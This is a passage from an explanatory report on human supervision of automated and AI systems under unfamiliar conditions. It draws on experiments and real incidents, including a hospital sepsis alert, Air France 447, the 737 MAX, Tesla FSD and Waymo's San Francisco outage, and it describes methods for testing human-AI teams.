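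Two trials per person is very little data, and participants knew in advance that they would lose the aid. Unlike Bauer and colleagues' experiment, this one had no group that worked unaided throughout. Another possible explanation is that some participants kept a habit of stopping early, which they had picked up while the aid was doing the searching. Participants made about 17 moves before answering in the last two trials, compared with an average of about 20 across the unaided trials, and people who made more moves tended to be more accurate. Such a habit should be easier to correct than a missing skill.

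These experiments show people failing to learn. Losing an established skill can take far longer than an online session, so much of the evidence of such loss comes from workplaces. Bauer and colleagues review several of these workplace studies. At one IT services company, software took over fixed-asset accounting, and the accountants' loss of skill became apparent only when they lost access to the software. Research on auditors also reports a loss of knowledge, but a study of business software in Egypt found none.

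Nobody in these workplaces assigned the software at random. A company may introduce it in the same year that its most experienced staff retire, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the two effects. If the nurses' unaided judgement got worse in the two years after the ward alert was introduced, the alert could be responsible, but so could sicker patients or new recruits. The hospital would need to compare similar wards without the alert, or switch the alert on and off at random.

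### Degree of automation

How badly a takeover goes may also depend on how much of the task the system was doing. Researchers call this the degree of automation, and divide a task into four stages to describe it. In a hospital, a system might draw attention to abnormal readings (acquiring information), combine them into a diagnosis (analysing it), recommend a treatment (selecting an action) or run the infusion pump (carrying it out). The degree of automation is higher if the system covers later stages or does more within a stage. For example, a system that starts a treatment unless the doctor vetoes it is more automated than one that offers her several to choose from.

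In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated how well that ranking matched the ranking of people's results. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if performance improves with every step up in automation and −1 if it worsens with every step. Tau averaged 0.51 for routine performance, when the automation was working, and −0.34 for performance after the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand. People's awareness of the situation also declined with more automation (−0.29). Workload seemed to fall, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

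This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The harm seemed most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. The ward alert stops just short of selecting actions because it names a probable cause and leaves the treatment to people, but a version that recommended an antibiotic would be selecting one.

The result for performance after failure rests on about half of the 18 experiments, some of which found no effect. Tau is also a measure of order, so it can't show whether people became slightly or much worse. In a reply to another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from their parts, so researchers should develop design principles inductively.

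### Twelve seconds slower

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of the test with 204 students, more than most laboratory studies of this kind have. The students acted as air traffic controllers in a simulation. They accepted aircraft into their sector, handed them off at the other side, and looked for pairs that would come too close together. After 30 minutes of manual practice, half of the students received a system that highlighted every pair flying at the same altitude on converging paths, but they still had to judge which of these pairs were truly in conflict. The other half received a system that resolved conflicts itself by sending one of the aircraft 1,000 feet higher.

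Over three half-hour sessions, both systems correctly handled 24 of 30 conflicts and missed the same six. Students with the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the missed conflicts. At 510 knots, a typical airliner's speed, an aircraft covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time. The simulation required aircraft to stay 5 nautical miles apart.

The delay agrees with the meta-analysis, but some of the other results don't. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they caught. Workload was lower with more automation, but not significantly. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure routine conflict detection, so the experiment can't show whether the more automated system had the expected benefit to offset the delay. Students with the less automated system did, however, raise more false alarms.

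Every three minutes, the simulation paused and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement on a scale from 1 to 10. When a student's workload was one point above her own average, the odds that she caught the next missed conflict were lower by a factor of 1.75. For fatigue, the factor was 1.4. Students caught more of the missed conflicts when their trust was higher than usual, which is surprising if trust makes people complacent. An earlier study by the same group found that rising trust slowed people down. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust may sometimes reflect a better sense of when the system will fail.

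None of this tested an unfamiliar situation. The missed conflicts were the kind the students had practised, and the system failed often enough that they could expect it to. The 12 seconds are therefore the delay in returning to a familiar task when the failure is not very surprising.

### Looking at the obstacle and driving into it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three experiments in which drivers on a Swedish test track faced a failure they did not expect. The 106 participants were Volvo employees, none of whom worked on developing automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo that steered itself and followed another car, mostly at 70 km/h, with no other traffic. The automation worked almost perfectly for half an hour. Then the car in front swerved, revealing either a stationary balloon car or a filled rubbish bag about three seconds ahead.

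The drivers could see the object from a curve 14 seconds before they would reach it, but the car in front hid it again when the road straightened. In the first experiment, the Volvo braked by itself. In the other two it did nothing, and 76 drivers had to steer or brake. Of these, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

All the drivers knew that they had to supervise the car at all times and could override it by steering or braking. In the second experiment, written instructions stressed that they must intervene whenever necessary. In the third, the drivers had attended a class about a week earlier on the car's limitations and the risky situations to look out for, with videos of what a driver should do. The car also warned drivers if they looked away too much, and some had to keep their hands on the wheel. The warnings kept their eyes on the road and, where required, their hands on the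 wheel.

The researchers conclude that these drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. After the car had handled everything for 30 minutes, they expected it to handle this too. In terms of the four steps, they noticed the object but failed to diagnose the situation, because seeing a bag in the road did not tell them that the car would not stop for it. An eye-tracking camera can check only whether the driver has looked.

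The test track probably influenced the result. A driver who sees a balloon car on a closed road, with two researchers in the vehicle, may reasonably think the balloon car is part of the demonstration. All the drivers used the automation, so the experiments can't show how many would have hit the object while driving by hand with three seconds' notice. Still, so many people crashed after a class on this exact danger that the result is a bad sign for any plan that relies on telling supervisors about a system's limits.

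Drivers can do much better when the car issues a takeover request. In another test-track experiment, the request came before the car in front moved aside to reveal roadworks. Every driver switched off the automation well ahead of the roadworks, and none crashed. This warning was possible only because the experimenters knew the roadworks were there, whereas a system operating out of distribution may not detect that a request is needed.

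### The first failure

People often respond much worse to the first failure of a reliable system than to later ones, which researchers call the first-failure effect. The usual explanation, that they have come to trust the system too much, may not be enough. Suppose the nurse has worked 500 shifts with the ward alert and never seen it fail. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of a rare event, adds one to the number of failures and two to the number of trials, which gives 1 in 502, or 0.2% per shift. After a failure on her 501st shift, the estimate rises to 2 in 503, or 0.4%, which is still too low to justify watching the software all night.

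If she nevertheless handles the second failure far better, it is probably because she now knows what a failure looks like and what to do about it. This knowledge may not carry over from one fault to another, so in unfamiliar conditions a person can be as unprepared for a later failure as for the first. A nurse who has lived through a network outage will recognise the next one, but she may be no better prepared for a sensor that reports plausible but wrong temperatures.

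Louw et al. (2016) exposed 75 drivers to critical and non-critical events after a period of automated driving, using fog or extra tasks to keep some of them from watching the road. These affected where drivers first looked when asked to attend to an event, but the differences disappeared within a second, and the groups did not differ in how many drivers crashed. The drivers who crashed at the first critical event had looked around erratically. Drivers adapted where they looked as they experienced more events.

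Startle and surprise can both disrupt the first moments of a takeover. Startle is a brief reflex to something sudden and intense, such as a loud alarm. The person blinks and tenses, and may interrupt what she is doing. Surprise is a mismatch between what she expected and what she finds, and it can happen without startle, as when a nurse discovers at 5 a.m. that her screen has shown the same numbers for two hours. Surprise can last much longer than startle because she has to replace her explanation of the night so far, while patients may be getting worse.

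Surprise can impair one part of a person's performance while improving another. *Prepared for the expected but unready for the unexpected* (Massironi, Petilli and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in a driving simulation braked more slowly when distractors did not match their expectations, but kept to their lane more precisely. A test that measured only lane-keeping would have shown only the improvement.

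Stress can make it harder to find a new explanation because it narrows attention. A person under threat or time pressure tends to concentrate on whatever seems most important and neglect the rest, which helps if she has picked the right thing. A nurse who runs to a patient whose monitor is sounding an alarm may save him, but if the monitor is faulty, she may not hear a patient across the corridor who needs her. Unfamiliar situations make the wrong choice more likely, because her sense of what is important comes from familiar ones. Stress is also a greater problem for someone out of practice, because a skill she hasn't practised takes more attention than one she can perform automatically.

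### When taking over makes things worse

A supervisor may act too late or not at all, but she can also step in when she should have left the system alone. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a simulated robot that explored tunnels by itself. The 27 participants watched four recorded runs on maps with steep slopes, narrow passages and dead ends. In each run they could intervene once, by marking a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation to measure how much ground the robot covered as a result.

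The 11 novices intervened earliest, often as soon as the robot stopped or came close to a wall. The more experienced participants gave it time to free itself. Jiang and colleagues report that the robot covered more ground after help from the intermediate and experienced groups than alone or after help from novices, and that novices' help made no significant difference. This was partly because of where novices sent the robot. In one tunnel, novices and intermediates directed it into a passage that was too tight, while the experienced participants steered it away.

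Confidence was a poor guide to any of this. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 and experienced participants at 6.8, while the intermediates, who knew enough to see the difficulties, averaged 4.2. (Only 19 people answered the question.)

These results are tentative. Only five participants were experienced, and some of them had used the same simulator for years, so the study is better evidence about knowing a particular robot than about handling unfamiliar situations. The main significance tests also appear to treat each person's four runs as if they came from four different people, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

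In one of the four runs, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no serious trouble until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one, and only a few participants noticed and corrected the mistake. Most participants, especially novices, said they would prefer the robot to ask for help. That would work for a robot stuck against a wall, because it can detect that it isn't moving, but the robot in the long tunnel was driving normally, so nothing would have prompted it to ask.

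## What have real failures shown?

The participants in these experiments worked for an hour or two while researchers watched, with little at stake. Investigators, regulators and companies have documented failures in which people had real responsibility for the outcome. Three of five such cases involved machine learning: a hospital sepsis alert, Tesla's driver assistance and Waymo's robotaxis. The other two, the autopilot of Air France 447 and a flight-control function of the Boeing 737 MAX, were conventional automation, which follows rules that engineers write. Only the sepsis alert is decision support in the strict sense, because the other four systems drive or fly by themselves while people supervise.

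### More alerts from fewer patients

The University of Michigan Hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alert between three and four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses complained of too many warnings. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked the nurses' impression against the model's output at 24 hospitals in four health systems, counting at most one alert per patient per day.

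| Week, relative to each hospital's first Covid-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

In the first week, the share of patients setting off alerts rose although the number of alerts did not. Hospitals had cancelled elective operations, so the healthier patients were missing. Their absence can't explain the later weeks. Even if none of them would have set off an alert, the share after three weeks would have been only about 14% (953 out of 6,634). By then the hospitals were getting about 400 more alerts a day than before, from two thirds as many patients.

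It is less clear whether the extra alerts were wrong. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* calls the alerting spurious, and one of its authors chairs the hospital committee that made the decision. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, but they point out that more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have concerned people who were in danger. However, hospitals had built their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infection, so even a correct warning about a patient with a virus could lead a nurse to start the wrong response. The case is therefore good evidence that staff can recognise when an alert has stopped being useful, but weaker evidence that they can recognise errors.

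The nurses noticed a sudden change in volume, but steady inaccuracy is much harder to see from the bedside. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an external validation (a test by people other than the developer) of the same model on 38,455 hospitalisations. The AUC was 0.63. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before any independent evaluation, and its routine users had not recognised how poorly it performed. According to the review, this was because clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge a model's performance across a population.

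*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* suggests that the model had looked better on paper because much of what it had learned was to detect doctors' own suspicion of sepsis. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but the figure fell to 63% when testers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. If the model did rely on doctors' suspicion, a pandemic that changed which tests they ordered would also have changed the alerts, regardless of its effect on patients' temperatures.

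Nurses' complaints led to action at Michigan because a committee was responsible for the alert and could turn it off. In their letter, Finlayson and colleagues recommend that other hospitals set up such a committee, make it easy for clinicians to report concerns, and tell whoever reported a concern what happened next. They also suggest first running a model in a new setting without showing anyone its output.

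### Air France 447: control returned to a confused crew

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet between Rio de Janeiro and Paris when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the tubes it used to measure airspeed. The aircraft hit the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, killing all 228 people on board.

The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, found that the measured airspeeds disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to "alternate law", a mode in which the computers no longer keep the pilots from stalling the aircraft. The automation had detected a degraded condition and handed control to the pilots, much as an out-of-distribution detector is supposed to do.

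AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) notes that the captain had left the cockpit before the trouble started, leaving two copilots at the controls. The one flying rolled the aircraft too strongly from side to side and pulled the nose up sharply, which destabilised the flight path. Neither pilot connected the missing airspeed readings with the procedure for that situation, and the crew was late to realise how far the aircraft had departed from its path. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* quotes the BEA as writing that failed attempts to understand the situation and the breakdown of teamwork "fed on each other until the total loss of cognitive control". This took about a minute, the period in which startle and surprise do most damage.

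An aircraft stalls when the angle between its wings and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, becomes so steep that the wings lose lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The last values on the flight recorder show the nose 16 degrees up while the aircraft was falling at almost 11,000 feet per minute. A stall warning had sounded, but the A330 did not directly display the angle of attack, so the pilots would have had to work it out from other instruments just after losing confidence in one of them.

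The crew completed one of the four steps of a takeover, noticing that something was wrong, but failed at another, diagnosis. When an autopilot disconnects, its supervisors learn that it has stopped flying, but not which of their readings to believe or how to control the aircraft. These pilots learned of the disconnection at the moment they had to take over. A ward alert that displays "no prediction available" would leave a nurse in a similar position, although she would usually have more than a minute to respond.

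The BEA issued 25 recommendations. According to The Independent's *Final verdict on Air France 447*, they focused on how much modern pilots depend on their computers, and the accident contributed to later reforms of pilot training.

### An assumption about pilots

Before an airliner carries passengers, its manufacturer has to analyse what could fail and how serious each failure would be. The seriousness often depends on how pilots respond, so the analysis includes an assumption about what they will do. For the 737 MAX, one of the failures Boeing analysed was unintended activation of MCAS, flight-control software that automatically pushes the nose down. False sensor readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board.

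The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations and published *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) before they ended. The NTSB was concerned that the pilots had not responded as the safety assessment assumed. It traced part of the problem to Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, which let manufacturers assume a response without clearly directing them to consider the effect of several cockpit alerts occurring at once. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the crews had faced "multiple alarms and alerts at the same time" (AVweb, *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*). He also stressed that the NTSB had not analysed the accident pilots' actions, so its recommendations don't establish whether a different crew would have saved either aircraft.

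A hypothetical example shows how much a safety analysis can depend on its assumption about how crews will respond. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 flights. If every crew handles it, it causes no accidents and an analyst can class it as a nuisance. But if one crew in ten fails to handle it, it causes one accident per million flights, which is far too many for an airliner. A simulator session could easily support the wrong figure, because pilots may respond correctly within seconds when they see the fault by itself, while in flight the same fault sets off five warnings, each with its own checklist.

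The NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations, which it could not enforce because it is not a regulator. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), they included having Boeing change alerts, procedures or training wherever pilots might not act as it had assumed, and having makers of most other passenger aircraft do the same. The NTSB also recommended that the FAA develop robust ways to check assumptions about pilots before relying on those assumptions.

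The failure involved no machine learning, but anyone who relies on human oversight makes the same kind of assumption. For example, the ward alert's operating envelope assumes that a nurse can respond within 15 minutes. The hospital may have based that on watching nurses respond to one alert on a calm afternoon.

### Warnings that came too late

In the Air France cockpit, the automation disconnected when its readings became unreliable, which gave the pilots some notice. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, is investigating whether Tesla's driver assistance fails to give drivers even that much. The system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras and machine learning, and the driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it also introduced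 a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's FSD in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, FSD did not detect that its vision was impaired, or it gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed crashes in which FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

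The drivers in the nine crashes presumably saw the same glare or dust through the windscreen. But a driver squinting into low sun doesn't know how much the glare is affecting the cameras, just as the drivers who saw a rubbish bag on the Swedish test track didn't know that the car would not brake for it. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the crashes may have been unaware either that conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to avert the danger themselves.

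Tesla started work on an improved detector on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In 2024 Tesla also changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA has asked why. Tesla may have been trying to spare drivers false or unnecessary alarms, but drivers can easily miss a silent yellow message when they are watching the road, as they should be.

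A hospital could ask the supplier of any out-of-distribution detector many of the agency's other questions. How many examples of fog, glare and dust did the training and test data contain? How many warnings were correct, how many were false, and how many times did the system fail to warn when it should have? What is the threshold, and has it changed? NHTSA also wants to know what Tesla gave up when it reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility.

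The conditions that Tesla's system can handle are also in dispute. NHTSA asked Tesla to list the conditions that the system can't recognise. It also asked whether several public statements were accurate, including Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" and a company post about driving in whiteouts. A driver who believes these statements has no reason to take over in fog.

NHTSA opened the case in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage of investigation. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). The agency gave Tesla until 12 August to answer its questions. The investigation was still open when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described it in October 2026, so the agency's findings remain concerns about a possible defect.

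### Hundreds of cars with the same question

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had more than 800 vehicles in the Bay Area. Many of them stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing.

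According to the company's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's software treats a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop but sometimes sends a remote employee a request to confirm that its choice is safe. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. They sent requests so quickly that a backlog formed, and vehicles waiting for replies added to the congestion.

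Waymo managers told a city hearing that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for the company's entire fleet, CBS News reports in *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. The hearing also revealed, as the company's account had not, that mobile data service failed during the power cut, so some vehicles lost contact with the staff meant to help them. Most pulled over and parked, but the city had 63 reports of vehicles stopped in junctions.

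City officials also struggled to reach Waymo. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reproduces a text message the mayor sent the company's chief executive at 5:46 p.m., telling her that one of her cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended service at 6 p.m. but did not immediately tell him. At 8:24 p.m., the chief executive wrote that all the reported locations were clear.

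### Why 70 people can be plenty and far too few

A company that supervises vehicles remotely needs far fewer supervisors than vehicles, because most vehicles don't need help at any given moment. The usual staffing calculation assumes that requests for help are independent. Suppose 70 supervisors serve a fleet of 2,400 vehicles, each vehicle requests help every two hours on average, and a reply takes two minutes. (Only the staff of 70 is a real figure.) The fleet then sends 20 requests a minute and keeps 40 supervisors busy on average. If requests are independent, the number of busy supervisors varies around 40 with a standard deviation of about √40, or 6.3, and all 70 would be busy only about 0.001% of the time.

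Now let any two vehicles have a correlation ρ between their needs. If each of N vehicles needs help at a given moment with probability p, the variance of the number needing help is

Np(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Here N is 2,400 and p is 1/60. With ρ = 0, the standard deviation is 6.3, as before. With ρ = 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a month of records, the last factor is about 25 and the standard deviation rises to 31. A demand of 70 people is then less than one standard deviation above the average.

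When requests are independent, doubling the fleet doubles the average demand but raises the standard deviation by only about 40%, so a company can grow its fleet faster than its staff and still answer promptly. When requests are correlated, most of that advantage disappears. This is consistent with Waymo's account that it set up its confirmation requests early in its deployment and that they worked in smaller power cuts.

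During a power cut, the correlation is far above 0.01. Suppose that 800 of the 2,400 vehicles reach dark junctions and ask for help within five minutes, while the rest ask for help at their usual rate. The 70 supervisors can answer 35 requests a minute. After five minutes, more than 650 requests are waiting, and a vehicle that asks then will be stuck in its junction for nearly 20 minutes. The wait might be longer in practice, because stationary vehicles block others, which then need help too. In the records from every ordinary day, the same supervisors would have been idle more than 40% of the time.

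Out-of-distribution conditions tend to produce this pattern. A power cut, a dust storm or a faulty software update affects many machines together, so a system that refers its unfamiliar cases to people will refer most of them at once. The same event may also make those people unavailable or cut the connection to them. On the ward, a nurse might need five minutes to check one doubtful alert. If a fault in the laboratory's equipment casts doubt on all 28 patients, she needs two hours and 20 minutes, and a hospital that set its staffing by the number of doubtful alerts in a normal week will not have planned for that. The Covid-19 alerts also arrived together, within a few weeks when the remaining patients were sicker than usual.

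Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to NHTSA, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. But keeping enough staff for the worst evening of the year is expensive, and they can't help a vehicle that has lost its connection. Another remedy is to make waiting for help harmless, for example by having every vehicle pull over before it requests remote help.

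Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of confirmation requests from its vehicles. It began sending them information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions "more decisively", and it promised better emergency procedures and more training for emergency services. One informed decision for the whole fleet can replace hundreds of identical confirmations, but if that decision is wrong, every vehicle will make the same mistake without the individual check that might have caught it. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor interviewed by CBS News, favours this direction and thinks less human involvement would make the vehicles safer. He blames part of the trouble on regulators requiring the vehicles to have a mobile connection.

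Vehicles can still get stuck in large numbers even when they make fewer requests for help. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo vehicles got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco's Presidio. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some ran out of power and needed towing. Requests for help don't appear to have been the cause. A shared condition had again disabled many vehicles at once, when a company would normally expect them to fail one at a time.

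### Failures that leave no record

Investigations usually follow accidents, so they rarely cover cases in which a supervisor corrected the machine in time. Suppose a ward alert gives dangerous advice 1,000 times in one hospital, and nurses catch it 990 times. In a second hospital, it gives dangerous advice 100 times, and nurses catch it 90 times. Each hospital has ten injured patients and ten incident reports, and the reports may look much the same, even though nurses missed 1% of the dangerous advice in the first hospital and 10% in the second. Someone who read only the reports would see only the misses, and could wrongly conclude that nurses never catch dangerous advice.

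The Air France 447 investigation has the same gap. It shows in detail how one crew failed to cope with lost airspeed readings, but not how often crews fail. Estimating that would require finding all the flights on which the readings failed and the aircraft landed normally. The Michigan case has the opposite bias, because people know about it through a letter that staff published after they acted on the problem. A hospital where nurses tolerated the extra alerts, or learned to dismiss them, would have had less to report.

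Even counting the failures is difficult. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labels prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Companies also choose what to include in their accounts. Waymo's account of the power cut does not mention the lost mobile connections or the city's trouble reaching the company.

A case report also cannot show what would have happened without the automation. On the night of the power cut, San Francisco's emergency department advised residents to stay at home, and Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the dark traffic lights. Waymo has an interest in blaming the lights, but human drivers do jam junctions when the lights fail. Nobody knows how much shorter the queues would have been if the 800 robotaxis had been ordinary taxis.

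The comparison is even harder for Tesla, because people also crash in fog and glare when they drive themselves. Determining whether FSD makes such crashes more likely would require crash rates per mile in poor visibility with the system on and off, for similar drivers on similar roads. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for separate figures for fog and clear weather.

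## How should a person and an AI be tested together in unfamiliar conditions?

Unlike an accident investigator, a tester knows when the AI's advice is wrong, can count the errors people catch as well as the ones they miss, and can give the same cases to people who have no AI. According to *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024), many military systems rest on the assumption that a person will correct the machine's errors, but testers generally don't check that assumption effectively. They also tend to overlook the opposite error, in which a person overrules a machine that was right.

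Testing the person and the AI separately isn't enough to show how they will perform together. In the Ohio State experiment, nurses had little trouble with some patients until they saw the algorithm's misleading predictions about those patients. IDA, a research institute that advises the American military, recommends evaluating the team as well as its members, using quantitative, objective measures relevant to the mission.

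The tester first states the system's operating envelope, lists the ways conditions could fall outside it, and builds test cases from the list. People then work through the cases with and without the AI, whose advice is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Finally, the tester measures the results, and someone decides whether to use the system.

### From the envelope to a list of failures

A tester can take the ward alert outside its operating envelope by changing any of the envelope's four items: a woman who has just given birth, a network failure, a late blood test, or a nurse with two emergencies at once. Combinations also need testing, because a power cut can take down the network and delay the laboratory on the same night. Four items make only six pairs, but ten would make 45, so the tester has to pick the most likely and the most dangerous.

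Larwood and colleagues offer a method for finding less obvious failures. An analyst draws a diagram of what the person and the machine each do, marks every point where one passes information to the other, and asks a fixed set of questions at each point. The analyst checks whether the output is accurate for each subgroup, whether the errors follow a pattern, whether the same input always gives the same output, and whether a small change in the input greatly changes the output. The analyst also examines how the system reports its uncertainty, whether its performance declines gradually near the edge of the envelope, and whether people will use the output as the designer intended. The analyst then traces each failure to its causes and effects.

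When Larwood and colleagues applied this to their imaginary air traffic system, one failure they found was a recommended landing sequence that kept changing. An accuracy test would miss this, because every version of the sequence might be good. Similarly, if the ward alert's threshold is 50% and a patient's risk moves between 49% and 51% all night, the nurse gets a message every few hours even though the patient's condition has hardly changed.

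### Right and wrong advice

An unfamiliar patient doesn't always get wrong advice, so the test needs all four combinations.

| | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar to the alert | A man with pneumonia, labelled pneumonia | A man with pneumonia, labelled heart failure |
| Unfamiliar to the alert | A woman with sepsis three days after giving birth, labelled sepsis | A man with pesticide poisoning, labelled heart failure |

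If the tester left out the new mother and the mislabelled pneumonia, a nurse could get a perfect score by rejecting the alert whenever a patient seemed unusual, even if she couldn't tell when the alert was wrong.

To give the nurses wrong advice, a tester can use errors the model really made. These keep whatever makes the model's errors believable, but a model that is right 90% of the time has to process about 500 cases to produce 50 of them. Inventing errors is quicker. The National Academies describe "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a hidden person operates the system, and a tester could use this method to control exactly what advice appears. But invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones, which would make the nurses seem better at catching errors than they are.

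People also need to do the same cases without the AI. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct ones gave no significant improvement over no explanation. Without the group that got no explanation, a reader could easily have concluded from the difference between the other two that correct explanations help.

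The order of the sessions also matters, as an experiment on finding naval mines shows. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had 70 people look for mines in sonar images of the seabed. In some blocks of trials, software drew a box around anything it classified as a mine, and it was right on 83% of images.

| Block | Average accuracy |
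|---|---|
| Without the software, first time | 70% |
| With the software, fewer false alarms | 81% |
| With the software, more false alarms | 82% |
| Without the software, second time | 84% |

The software seems to add 11 or 12 points when compared with the first block, but nothing when compared with the fourth. The participants were novices and were apparently still learning the task during the first block. A tester can avoid mistaking the effect of practice for a benefit of the software by randomising the order, or by letting people practise until their scores stop rising. The people with the software also did no better than the software would have done alone.

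The participants should be people like those who will use the system. Orson Xu of Columbia University, lead author on a study of medical AI, says "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner" (MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*). A test on students therefore can't show that a system is safe for consultants, or vice versa.

### Where to find unfamiliar cases

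The cheapest source of unfamiliar cases is records that the developers kept out of training, such as those from another hospital, a later year or a particular group of patients. These are real cases with known outcomes, and hundreds of people can judge the same case. But the records include only changes that have already happened somewhere. The nurse also has to judge the patient from a screen and cannot walk over to the bed.

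A tester can instead damage ordinary cases on purpose, by blurring an image or deleting readings. The tester still knows the right answer and can increase the damage step by step to find the point at which people stop coping. However, the National Academies point out that real shifts, such as a change in the weather, often don't correspond to any simple alteration of an image. Similarly, deleting one in five ward readings at random is a poor imitation of a network failure, which stops every patient's readings at once.

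Experts can write cases that no archive contains, such as the poisoned man. They can target a known gap in the training data and make the case as hard as they like. But they can only write what they can imagine. A written case also has to mention the clue that solves it, such as the smell of pesticide on the man's clothes, whereas on the ward the nurse would have to notice the smell herself.

In a simulator, the tester can start a fault at a known second and time the response without risk to anyone. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a test environment in which researchers made the automation fail during missions. For the ward alert, the tester could freeze the screen while two simulated patients deteriorate. No other source measures response times as well. But people in a simulator usually expect something to go wrong, and no real patient will suffer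 if they are slow.

### Errors planted in real work

Seeded errors avoid some of that problem because people encounter them during an ordinary shift. Airport scanners, for example, can insert a fictional weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener stops the bag, the machine displays a message that the weapon was fictional. If she doesn't, her employer gets a record of the miss without anyone being harmed.

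The inserted picture has to look real, or screeners will learn to spot the insertion instead of the weapon. Knocton and colleagues inserted mines into their laboratory images. They measured the visual noise in each seabed image, added similar noise to an ideal picture of a mine, and placed the result in the scene with a plausible shadow. But half of their images contained a mine. People who see targets that often may search differently from people who see one a year, so the detection rate measured in the laboratory may not apply at sea.

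Seeded errors can also help estimate how many real errors went unrecorded because nobody noticed them. Suppose a hospital plants 50 wrong alerts over a year and nurses catch 45 of them, or 90%. In the same year, they report 180 real errors by the alert system. If real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, about 200 occurred and nurses missed about 20, but they missed more if the real errors are harder to catch.

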